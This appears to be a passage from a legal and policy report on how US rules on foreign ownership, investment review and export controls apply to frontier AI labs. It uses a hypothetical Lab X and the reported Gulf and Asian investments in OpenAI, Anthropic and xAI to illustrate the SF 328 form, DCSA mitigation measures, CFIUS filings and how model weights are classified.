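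Brokers hold most listed shares in their own names, so a lab listed on a stock market may not know who owns a small stake in it. Larger holders are easier to find, because US securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares to disclose it publicly on a Schedule 13D or 13G. The lab attaches those filings to its SF 328. If brokers or other nominees hold 5% or more of a class of voting shares, the lab must also report whether any investor has tried, even unsuccessfully, to influence its strategy or management appointments.

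Listing on a stock exchange can also simplify a company's ownership and control, because preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares and early investors usually lose their special board and information rights. An investor who bought 5% of one funding round may then hold a much smaller percentage of a single large class of shares. However, the company can no longer choose who buys its shares.

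### What DCSA weighs

A lab must disclose a foreign holding of 5% or more, but no percentage automatically puts it under FOCI. The NISPOM rule (eCFR) treats a lab as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the lab's management or operations in a way that could put classified information or contracts at risk, even if the foreign interest hasn't used that power.

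The regulations leave some doubt about private foreign investors. The NISPOM rule refers to a "foreign government" that exercises this power or could do so in future, which, read literally, would exempt them. The programme's directive to agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, refers instead to any "foreign interest". DCSA probably follows the broader meaning, since the rest of the NISPOM rule also treats private foreign owners as a risk. Either wording covers a sovereign wealth fund.

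DCSA considers eight factors together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorisation
- the company's compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would see
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including whether it is a majority or minority holding
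- security and information-sharing agreements between the governments involved
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that could let a foreign interest control or influence the company

If a lab has sovereign wealth funds among its shareholders, the foreign-government ownership would count against it in a FOCI review, though less so if the funds held only small minority stakes. An export-control violation could also make a later review harder, even if the violation had nothing to do with classified work.

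If a company answers yes to any question on the SF 328, DCSA assesses how significant the answer is. It decides whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk that creates and which measures, if any, would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company can appeal a FOCI finding.

A foreign investment is likely to cause more delay if a lab accepts it just before applying for a clearance than after getting one. If DCSA finds that an applicant is under FOCI, the applicant cannot get a clearance until effective measures are in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates those measures in good faith, provided that classified information doesn't seem to be at risk. When a cleared lab begins negotiating a merger with or takeover by a foreign buyer, it must notify DCSA and submit a plan for dealing with the foreign control.

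### Foreign investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

All three companies have raised money from foreign investors. Their funding announcements give a rough idea of the size of the stakes, but such announcements rarely cover the voting, board and information rights that DCSA would examine.

OpenAI's largest foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. SoftBank said it held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it committed another $30 billion in February 2026. SoftBank's stake alone would require OpenAI to answer yes to question 1, and OpenAI would also have to disclose its Japanese joint venture with SoftBank. Abu Dhabi's MGX has been a shareholder since OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024.

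Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC led the round with Coatue, a US investment firm. MGX was a co-lead, and the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's state-owned Temasek also took part. Investors in the round bought about 8% of the company, so one of them would have needed to supply almost two-thirds of the money to get 5%. But $1.5 billion would have bought 5% of the shares issued in the round, and one of the lead investors could easily have spent that much. Anthropic's answer to question 1 could therefore depend on earlier purchases and on whether each round's shares count as a separate class.

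The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX also invested in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion. SpaceX acquired xAI in February, in a deal that reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. A 5% stake in xAI, exchanged for SpaceX shares, became about 1% of the combined company. xAI's Gulf investors are therefore probably well below the threshold for the combined company, unless they also owned SpaceX shares.

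Later funding rounds and private share sales will change these percentages. DCSA would rely on the company's shareholder records and investor agreements, which could differ from the announcements.

### Lab X fills in the form

Suppose Lab X, a US company, is applying for a facility clearance. It has three foreign investors and gets a quarter of its revenue from abroad. All its directors and managers are US citizens with no foreign positions, and it has no foreign subsidiaries or debts.

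| Holder | Share of Lab X | Board rights | At or above the 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund A | 8% | None | Yes |
| Gulf fund B | 12% | An observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote | Yes |
| Singapore fund | 4% | None | No, unless it holds 5% of one class or has affiliates that bring it to 5% |
| US founders, staff and investors | 76% | Elect the directors | No, unless a foreign person controls or owns part of one of the US funds |

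Lab X's answers would look like this:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign shareholders | Yes | Funds A and B each hold more than 5% |
| 2. Foreign businesses it owns | No | It has no foreign subsidiaries |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | No | An observer is not a board member |
| 4. Foreign power over decisions | No, if the investor agreements contain no vetoes or appointment rights | Observing a meeting gives no power to decide |
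| 5. Foreign contracts | Yes | It has investor agreements and overseas customers |
| 6. Foreign debt | No | It has none |
| 7. Foreign revenue | Yes | Its foreign share is 25%, above the 15% limit |
| 8. Managers' foreign roles | No | They have none |
| 9. Any other influence | No, if it has described the observer's rights elsewhere | This question covers only what the other answers leave out |

The answers to questions 1, 5 and 7 would each be enough to start a DCSA assessment, but they are not equally serious. Fund B is likely to get the most attention. Its observer cannot vote, but could learn about Lab X's plans and try to persuade directors during meetings. DCSA would want to know which papers the observer receives, and whether the investor agreement gives fund B a veto over decisions such as the budget or a change of chief executive. A veto like that would probably change the answer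 to question 4 to yes.

Fund A's 8% gives it little power on its own. But if both Gulf funds belong to the same government, Lab X must report their combined 20%, and DCSA could reasonably treat them as one investor. The Singapore fund would matter more if it bought all its shares in the latest round. If that round created a class worth 20% of the company, the fund's 4% stake would be a fifth of that class.

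The foreign revenue matters less if it comes from thousands of small subscribers. A single foreign customer that provides 6% of Lab X's revenue could pressure the lab by threatening to leave, and Lab X would have to name that customer. The worst case would be a large customer owned by the same government as fund B, because that government would then have influence as both an owner and a buyer.

Lab X probably couldn't just summarise its foreign contracts by country either, because they bring in far more than 5% of its income.

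On these facts, DCSA could reasonably find that no foreign investor has the power to direct Lab X. It might still ask for a mild measure to keep the two Gulf funds away from classified work. If fund B had a veto or a voting director, DCSA would probably set stricter conditions.

### Extending the rules to unclassified contracts

Lab X could avoid these requirements today by staying out of classified work. That may change under Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, which directs the Pentagon to examine a wider group of contractors for foreign influence. The Pentagon published its proposed contracting rule in the Federal Register on 7 May 2026.

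The proposal would apply to defence contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, even if no one on the project sees classified information. Bidders would submit the SF 328 and contact details for any foreign beneficial owners. Contracting officers could not award, extend or modify a covered contract unless the company had "eligible" status in DCSA's online system. Companies would have to put any required measures in place within 90 days. If a later change might place a company or one of its subcontractors under FOCI, the company would have three business days to report it.

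The proposed test for a company without a clearance is broader than the test for classified work. It covers foreign power over the company that could endanger "sensitive data, systems, or processes", as well as influence that could harm its performance of the contract. DCSA would assess the risk, but the part of the Pentagon that needs the work would decide whether the company must reduce it, according to *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, a guide by the law firm Bradley. The same foreign investor could therefore be acceptable for one contract but not another.

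The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies. The Pentagon started with the 3,774 firms that win contracts of this size in an average year, then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder. The estimate is rough. It seems to leave out the bidders themselves, and it omits purchases under purely commercial procedures because the Pentagon cannot predict how many of them the rule would cover.

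DCSA's FOCI caseload would rise from about 2,000 a year to more than 40,000, according to *FOCI Expansion Rule*, an article by ISI Defense, which serves defence contractors. Even half that increase would be a serious problem for an agency that already misses about half of its yearly assessments of cleared facilities. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, warned of purchasing delays and barriers for subcontractors, and asked the Pentagon to set clear timelines for DCSA's reviews.

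The Pentagon originally scheduled the rule for 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*, but public comments did not close until 6 July 2026. ISI Defense reported that DCSA expected a final rule by 1 October. A guide Bradley published after the comment period closed describes the rule as not yet final.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would lower the threshold for these requirements from $5 million to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The requirements would then apply to much smaller sales of AI services, unless those sales qualified for the rule's commercial exception. As of July, the full Senate had not yet acted on the bill.

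### Would sales of frontier models be exempt?

The proposal generally exempts commercial products and services. Procurement rules define these broadly, to include products that private customers normally use and that a company has sold or offered to the public. Ordinary subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude should qualify easily, as should standard access to a model through a lab's API. If the Pentagon buys 50,000 standard subscriptions, the lab probably won't have to file an SF 328 for that contract, even if it costs more than $5 million.

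However, a senior official could remove the exemption from a contract that creates a risk to national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon hasn't yet named this official or explained in detail how they would decide. Lawyers and trade groups have complained that the exemption is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

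The Pentagon's reasoning suggests that it won't want to exempt every commercial sale. It argues in the proposal that the risk comes from who owns a company, "not necessarily what is being procured", and that a blanket exemption would exclude contracts Congress meant to cover. The official would have an obvious reason to consider a frontier model that searches military networks for software vulnerabilities, or processes large amounts of sensitive personnel data, even if private companies bought the same model.

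A lab might also lose the exemption by customising its product. Minor changes for a government customer don't normally stop a product from being commercial, but a model trained specifically for military planning may have no real civilian equivalent.

The proposed policy exempts commercial products and services, but the contract clause that prime contractors would pass on to subcontractors, for subcontracts above $5 million, has no such exception. A lab that sells standard model access to a defence firm for a non-commercial project could therefore be asked for an SF 328, which wouldn't happen if it sold the same access directly to the Pentagon. This may be a drafting mistake that the final rule will correct.

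Some Pentagon AI deals may also fall outside the rule because the department often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements that are generally exempt from the ordinary procurement regulations. A lab with one of these agreements might not have to file the form until it wins a follow-on production contract.

The proposal would add little paperwork for a lab with a facility clearance, because DCSA already has its SF 328. It would matter most to a lab with foreign shareholders that sells only unclassified services. That lab could win a contract on price and quality, then have to wait for DCSA to finish examining its investors before signing it.

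## Choosing a measure to limit foreign investors' control

If DCSA finds that a lab is under FOCI, the lab must agree on a mitigation measure with the agency before it can get a clearance. The Information Security Oversight Office's directive to agencies, *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), sets out five standard measures for foreign ownership. The right one depends mainly on whether the foreign investor can put someone on the board and whether it effectively owns or controls the company. The size of the stake matters less. Andrew McAllister of Holland & Knight explains that a passive 40% stake would concern the government less than a 25% stake with a right to board representation.

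### The five measures

The table lists the measures from mildest to strictest. It draws on the directive and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, which describes the agency's usual board arrangements.

| Measure | When it fits | Who sits on the board | What the foreign investor keeps | Classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat | The existing directors | Its shares and votes | No extra limit |
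| Security control agreement | US owners control the company, but the investor has a right to a seat | At least one cleared outside director, plus the investor's director | Its shares, votes and seat | No extra limit |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two directors for the investor | Its shares and a minority voice on the board | Secret and below; anything more sensitive may need a special finding |
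| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Legal title and a veto over five major decisions | No extra limit |
| Voting trust | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The same veto, but not legal title | No extra limit |

A board resolution is a light burden because it does not change who sits on the board. The directors name the foreign shareholders, state how much they own, and certify that these shareholders will not have classified information or hold positions that could influence classified work. DCSA's example is a British citizen who owns 10% of a company and cannot appoint a director. Some small investors raise other concerns, such as close operational ties, and DCSA can then ask for a special board resolution with extra conditions. ISI's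 *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance* reports that these are the most common FOCI plans in use, and that about 920 of 13,129 cleared facilities have some kind of plan.

Under a security control agreement, the lab must recruit an outside director who is a US citizen living in the United States, holds a clearance, and has had no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. An independent director already on the lab's board therefore can't fill the role. The outside director and the cleared officers who are also company directors serve on a government security committee, which supervises classified and export-controlled work. The foreign investor's representative, called an inside director, can vote on ordinary business but can't see classified information.

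A special security agreement uses the same committee. It differs in requiring outside directors to outnumber inside directors, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. A foreign company that owns all the shares would therefore still have only a minority of the seats. Outside directors owe the usual duties to shareholders but must also insulate the company from its main shareholder, which ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work* describes as a point of friction with the rest of the board.

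A proxy agreement takes almost all power away from the owner. Three cleared US citizens, approved by DCSA and with no previous ties to either company, vote the owner's shares and run the business as they see fit. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its shares as security, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. The owner could not replace the chief executive or choose which models the lab trains. A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

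The company must also be able to survive as a business without the owner. A maker of aircraft parts with steady orders might manage this easily, but a frontier lab that needs several billion dollars from its owner for each new generation of models probably couldn't. DCSA would also have good reason to doubt that the proxy holders were independent of an owner who paid for the lab's computers.

Whichever of these measures is used, the company's board must report on compliance every year. For all of them except the board resolution, DCSA also meets the company's oversight body at least once a year. Special security agreements and proxy agreements expire after five years. DCSA usually starts from a template, but it can add non-standard terms, as White & Case's *FOCI Update* notes. In exceptional circumstances, the government can give limited access to classified information to a company that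 is unable or unwilling to accept any measure.

The directive treats foreign influence differently when it doesn't come from ownership. A lab whose problem is a foreign lender might renegotiate or repay the loan, and one whose problem is a large foreign customer might find other customers or put its classified work in a separate part of the company.

### Proscribed information

The special security agreement is the only standard measure that limits the type of classified work a company can do. The limit applies to "proscribed information", which covers five categories:

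- Top Secret information
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods
- information from special access programmes
- communications security information, such as material about codes and encryption equipment
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons

Before a company under a special security agreement can see any of this information, the government must make a national interest determination, which is a finding that the access is consistent with US national security. Under the 2018 directive, DCSA makes the determination for Defense Department work while it decides on the company's clearance. For three of the categories, it needs another agency's agreement: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information, the National Security Agency for communications security, and the Department of Energy for Restricted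 Data. Each agency has 30 days to answer but can take longer if it asks for more information. If one refuses, the company cannot have that agency's information but can still work with the other categories.

When the government revised the directive, companies complained about these determinations, and most of the comments asked it to abolish them. The government refused but simplified them. An approval can now cover later contracts on the same terms, so the company doesn't have to start again at each renewal. A 2018 law also removed the requirement for some established companies whose owners come from close allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia, but a company with a Gulf owner would not qualify.

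This limit matters a lot for a frontier lab because planning and intelligence work is often Top Secret. A lab under a special security agreement could be offered a Top Secret contract and be unable to start it. Another statute bars companies that a foreign government controls from receiving Defense Department contracts that require proscribed information, unless the department grants a waiver. Under the directive, a proxy agreement or voting trust can cancel out a foreign government's control, so a state-owned lab that wanted this work would probably have to accept one of them.

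### Plans for shared services, offices and research

The agreement settles who has power on the board, and supporting plans govern employees' daily dealings with the foreign owner. In Holland & Knight's *Everyone Come To Play* (2026), McAllister calls the result a "bubble" around the American company. One of the plans, the technology control plan, sets out who can access controlled technology. DCSA decides which plans a company needs and must approve them before the measure is final.

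The plans mostly concern "affiliates", such as the foreign parent and the other companies it owns. The agreement defines the term, so a lab with several sovereign investors should check whether the definition also covers a fund's other companies.

#### Computing and communications

An affiliated operations plan lists every service, employee or business arrangement that the company shares with an affiliate. The company must describe the risks and explain how it will control them, and DCSA must approve most arrangements before they start. *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, a guide from DCSA's predecessor, DSS, gives the example of an affiliate that offers the company payroll software below the market price and could later threaten to withdraw it.

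Cheap computing power from a foreign owner creates the same problem on a much larger scale. If a lab trains its models in its owner's data centres, the owner could delay a training run or raise the price without voting its shares. The lab would need to show DCSA that it could get computing power elsewhere, which could be difficult when chips are scarce. If the lab and its owner rent servers from the same American cloud company, the lab must still list this in the plan, because the guide counts a shared supplier as an affiliated operation. Separate accounts and contracts would probably make this arrangement acceptable.

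An electronic communications plan covers email, telephone and video calls with affiliates. The lab must also consider who runs its network. In a template revised in 2020, DCSA asks companies to explain how they will prevent export violations if a third party administers the network. If an affiliate's engineers had administrator rights over the lab's systems, they might be able to read its messages or copy its model weights. A careful lab would run its own accounts and keep its logs away from the affiliate, even if the corporate group shared software.

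#### Offices and visits

DSS guidance from 2012 does not allow a company under one of these agreements to share premises with an affiliate. DSS alone decides what counts as sharing, and being in the same building or campus can be enough. If the two are close to each other but not sharing premises, the company needs an approved facilities location plan. DSS's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) asks for diagrams of the walls and access controls, and a list of common areas, including car parks, cafeterias and gyms.

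An AI lab might have to give up a research floor it shares with its owner's AI institute. Moving the institute next door may not be enough if the two groups still share a canteen.

A visitation plan sets out how the company approves and records meetings with affiliates. Under a special security agreement, the government security committee decides how much notice it needs for routine business visits. Under a proxy agreement there are no routine visits, so a parent company's researcher could not simply come to a weekly seminar.

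#### Joint research

Joint research with an affiliate also belongs in the affiliated operations plan. The lab can usually do it if the terms are commercial and the lab's board makes the final decisions. The main risk is that, through the research, the affiliate gains power over the lab's plans or learns what government customers need. If the lab puts an affiliate's technology into a product for classified work, the guide recommends testing the technology first and telling the customer.

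That advice could affect a lab that uses training data, software or a base model from its owner's research group. Testing a base model for hidden behaviour is much harder than testing an ordinary component, so the lab might find it easier not to use its owner's model in classified work. A lab that gives its parent early access to a new model must also describe this in its plan, because the guide includes services that the American company provides to an affiliate.

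An affiliate that helps with recruitment or compares salaries across the group could learn which employees hold clearances and what they work on. The lab can share combined figures instead of names and projects.

### The outcome for Lab X

Lab X has one Gulf investor with 8%, another with 12% and a board observer, and a Singapore fund with 4%. None can appoint a director. If DCSA wanted a measure at all, a board resolution would probably be enough. The lab could also agree to send the observer only unclassified papers and to exclude the observer from discussions of government work.

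Lab X should also check how it elects directors. Under ordinary voting, a holder of 12% cannot elect anyone without other shareholders' support. Some companies allow cumulative voting, in which shareholders can cast all their votes for one candidate. With nine directors up for election, a shareholder with more than a tenth of the votes can be sure of electing one. Fund B would exceed that share, so a board resolution would no longer be suitable.

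#### Fund B gets a seat and a veto

Suppose fund B keeps its 12% stake but gains a board seat and a veto. The seat alone would make a security control agreement the likely measure. Lab X would need at least one outside director, a government security committee and probably several supporting plans. It could still do Top Secret work without a national interest determination.

The effect of the veto depends on what it covers. Investors commonly have a veto over new shares that would rank ahead of their own, which gives them little power over daily management. With a veto over the annual budget or the choice of chief executive, however, fund B could stop the lab from running its classified work properly. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation* says that minority investors usually need only a board resolution or a security control agreement, unless they have extra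 control rights such as a veto over board decisions.

Fund B holds only 12% of Lab X, but if DCSA decided that the veto gave the fund effective control, DCSA could ask for a special security agreement. Lab X would then have to seat three outside directors and get a national interest determination for Top Secret work. Lab X would do better to renegotiate the veto before it applied for a clearance. Fund B could keep protection against dilution of its shares and give up any say over budgets, managers and government contracts.

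#### A foreign majority owner

Now suppose fund B buys 60% of Lab X. A security control agreement is no longer suitable, so the choice is between a special security agreement and either a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

Fund B would prefer the special security agreement because it would still be represented on the board. But the lab would need a determination for any proscribed information, and the statute on foreign governments would probably require a waiver for Defense Department contracts involving such information. A proxy agreement would remove those obstacles, but fund B would lose nearly all its control. A fund that paid for a majority to shape the company's strategy might refuse, and Lab X would also have to prove that it could survive without the fund's money.

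Lab X could instead put its classified work in a subsidiary and place only the subsidiary under a proxy agreement. The subsidiary would still depend on its parent for models, so DCSA would need to examine this dependence in the affiliated operations plan.

### Companies that work under these agreements

BAE Systems Inc., the American arm of the British arms maker BAE Systems, has operated for years under a special security agreement and is one of the Pentagon's larger contractors. Leonardo DRS, an American defence electronics company majority-owned by the Italian group Leonardo, spent years under a proxy agreement. Italy's government holds about 30% of Leonardo. A company with a large foreign owner, even one that is partly state-owned, can therefore do sensitive defence work.

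In 2010 the British parent of BAE Systems Inc. pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to make false statements to the American government, including about its promises to set up controls against bribery, and paid a $400 million fine. The case shows why DCSA should check what a foreign owner does instead of relying on its assurances. It doesn't show that the special security agreement failed, because the charges did not concern a leak of classified information through the US subsidiary, which continued its defence work.

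It is hard to tell how often the agreements themselves fail, because DCSA doesn't publish companies' annual compliance reports.

These defence firms are also an imperfect guide for AI labs, because they built their businesses around government contracts and have buildings, staff and products that they can separate from a foreign parent. A frontier lab sells much the same model to everyone, so its government work is harder to separate.

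### CFIUS review of the same investment

CFIUS can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Since reforms passed in 2018, it can also review some smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about those areas. A frontier lab could well be one of these companies because of its technology or the personal data it holds.

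Most filings are voluntary. A filing is mandatory if a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor that is buying 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. A filing can also be mandatory if exporting the company's technology to the investor would require a licence.

If Lab X is a sensitive company under these rules, CFIUS could review fund B's 12% stake because the fund has a board observer, but the government-ownership test wouldn't require a filing. CFIUS would probably have no power over fund A's passive 8% stake. Giving fund B a board seat and a veto would strengthen the case for reviewing its investment. A purchase of 60% would require a filing.

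CFIUS reviews a foreign investment in a cleared lab at the same time as DCSA works on FOCI. Each body has its own deadlines and can set its own conditions. If the lab and DCSA cannot agree on a mitigation measure, DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation of the transaction. CFIUS approval doesn't settle whether the lab can keep its clearance, and a FOCI agreement doesn't guarantee CFIUS approval. CFIUS conditions can also cover a lab's unclassified research and customer data.

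A CFIUS review nominally lasts 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. About 55% of full filings went to investigation in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Government shutdowns make the timetable less predictable. CFIUS reported that funding gaps had stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total. That figure appears to include the shutdown from February to the end of April 2026, which created a large backlog, according to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Cases involving negotiated conditions have slowed most. A lab that wants both new foreign money and a clearance should therefore start both processes early.

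Investors who skip a voluntary filing take a risk, because CFIUS can examine the deal later and force them to sell. *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) reports that in 2023 Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm had to give up its stake in an AI chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. The government can also go to court. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce a presidential order requiring two Chinese companies to sell their interests in Jupiter Systems, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

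The best-known Gulf case in AI concerns Cerebras, an American chip maker. G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi, was its largest customer and agreed to invest about $335 million for a stake above 5%. CFIUS reviewed the investment, and the delay forced Cerebras to postpone its stock market listing in 2024, according to the website TensorFeed. Critics in Washington feared that G42 could pass American technology to China. Cerebras listed in 2026 after the companies changed the terms of the deal.

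No public report of a CFIUS review of Gulf investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI seems to exist. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so a review may still have taken place. Or the investors may have taken passive stakes that CFIUS had no power to review. MLex (2026) reported in June that CFIUS was monitoring AI as it attracted foreign investors.

Gulf funds have complained that CFIUS is slow and hard to understand. The Treasury has been working on a Known Investor Program, which would give large repeat investors faster approval, and the administration was considering whether to include Gulf sovereign funds. Faster approval would help a lab close a funding round, but it wouldn't change what DCSA has to examine for a clearance.

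### Can a lab have sovereign investors and a clearance?

Some people argue that a company with money from authoritarian governments should not do classified work. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticised Anthropic for accepting investment from Abu Dhabi while warning about repressive governments' use of AI. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic once ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind.

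A company can legally have both foreign investors and a facility clearance. McAllister points out that even a company with a single foreign owner can hold a clearance if it accepts strict enough controls. Anthropic is a more direct example. Sovereign funds from the Gulf and Singapore joined its February funding round, and in August the court in its case against the Pentagon still listed its clearance as an undisputed fact. DCSA therefore hadn't treated this money as a reason to end the clearance, although it may have asked for a mitigation measure.

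Anthropic's share structure also limits what a foreign investor could do with its votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before its stock market listing, a trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on most other matters. A sovereign fund with ordinary shares therefore could not elect a director over the founders' objections. Unless the fund has separate contractual rights, its position closely matches the one for which the directive recommends a board resolution.

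The case for treating passive minority stakes lightly is therefore strong when the investor only owns shares, but weaker when the investing government is also a customer, lender or supplier. Saudi Arabia's Humain has about 0.24% of SpaceX after its investment in xAI, according to The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*, which cites Bloomberg. That stake gives it almost no voting power, but Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Humain and xAI also plan to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and offer xAI's chatbot there. If xAI came to depend on that data centre, Saudi Arabia could have more influence through electricity and chips than through its shares.

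MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It can benefit from good relations with these companies without a board seat, because they may want its money again. A board resolution can keep MGX's representatives away from classified information, but a lab's executives may still worry about the next funding round.

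DCSA can take this kind of dependence into account because it considers foreign influence from all sources together. However, DCSA has fewer standard tools for addressing it, since the five measures mostly restrict votes and board seats. DCSA can ask a lab to find other customers or lenders, but a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars may have few alternatives to the largest investors.

A lab that sells a Gulf government's fund 3% of its shares, with no special rights attached, can probably satisfy DCSA with a board resolution. If the lab then moves its main training runs to data centres that the same government owns, it should expect DCSA to ask for more, even though the fund's stake is unchanged.

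## Classifying models, weights and outputs under export rules

Export rules apply to every lab, unlike the limits on foreign investors, and they depend on what the lab hands over and who receives it. The rules have no single category for "an AI model". Lab X might keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on servers in Virginia, share training code with engineers in London, sell access to customers in fifty countries and generate millions of answers a day. It has to classify each of these separately. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government can fine a lab for a release that the lab didn't know was illegal.

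### Four questions for each item

For anything that leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, a lab can ask these questions in order:

1. Does the United States Munitions List describe it? If so, the ITAR apply. A lab that isn't sure can ask the State Department for a formal decision, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.
2. If not, do the EAR cover it? They cover almost everything that is in the United States or was made there, but generally not information and software that the owner has published.
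3. Is it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN)? Lawyers call an item that the EAR cover but the list omits "EAR99". It can go to most countries without a licence.
4. Does the recipient or the use require a licence anyway? A sale to a sanctioned company or a weapons programme can need one even for an EAR99 item. BIS can also impose a requirement on one company through an is-informed letter.

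The table applies these questions to four things that a lab holds, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Item | Do export rules cover it? | Does publication free it? | Listed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general-purpose model | Yes, the EAR | Yes, if anyone can download them | None since 19 November 2026 |
| Training code and methods | Yes, the EAR | Yes, for the parts released | Usually none, except for areas such as chip design and some hacking tools |
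| Access through a website or API | Disputed, because BIS long advised that remote use is not an export | No, because the weights stay private | None for access itself, though a new rule limits foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| One answer from the model | Yes, if it contains controlled technical information | Often, because many answers restate public information | Depends on the subject of the answer |

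### Weights

Weights are currently fairly easy to classify because the government has deleted the only entry written for them, ECCN 4E091. That entry came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which mostly concerned chips and was published in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office.

ECCN 4E091 covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training used at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition). Few if any models had passed that threshold at the time. Published weights were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

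A lab needed a licence to send listed weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. The rule also covered weights made abroad with American chips. If a company in Abu Dhabi had trained a large closed model on Nvidia processors in a data centre, the EAR would have applied to its weights.

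BIS never enforced the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, and it told its staff not to enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO concluded in May 2026 that it was, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

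The text of 4E091 therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, and a cautious lab had to consider that Commerce could resume enforcing it without writing a new rule. That risk ended on 19 November 2026, when an interim rule on remote computing formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed both 4E091 and the provision on weights made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

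Lab X can now probably treat the weights of a general-purpose model as EAR99 and copy them to its own servers in Ireland without a licence. It still can't send them to an embargoed country, a sanctioned company or a foreign weapons programme. The chip rules also still place some conditions on weights. Since January 2026 Commerce has considered sales of certain Nvidia chips to China case by case, and cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

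Lab X shouldn't build a long-term plan on the current gap, because BIS can fill it quickly. The bureau often issues interim rules that take effect before the public can comment. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also place certain models in 0Y521, a holding category for sensitive items that don't yet have their own entry.

#### Models trained for a military purpose

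A specialised model can fall under older entries that have nothing to do with AI. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that international lists control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. It is hard to describe a model that helps with homework, contracts and engineering as required for any one weapon, but much easier to make that case for a model trained on labelled radar signals to identify aircraft.

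Brockmann suggests looking at each stage of development for signs of purpose. Raw training data shows little, but someone who selects and labels data usually has a goal in mind. Most basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would fail the test, even if the finished model met it.

Suppose an aircraft maker gives Lab X secret test data for a fighter's radar and asks the lab to fine-tune a model on that data. The data is ITAR technical data, and the new weights may be too, since a user could extract parts of the data from them. Lab X should store those weights separately and deny foreign staff access to them. It should also ensure nobody merges them into its commercial model, because that could make every later version subject to ITAR.

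China's list of restricted exports describes AI technologies by what they do, whereas the American entry, 4E091, measured how much computing went into a model. In 2020 China added several AI technologies to its list, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. A computing threshold is easier to apply but is a poor measure of danger, because a small specialised model may be more useful to a weapons designer than a large general one.

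### Source code and training methods

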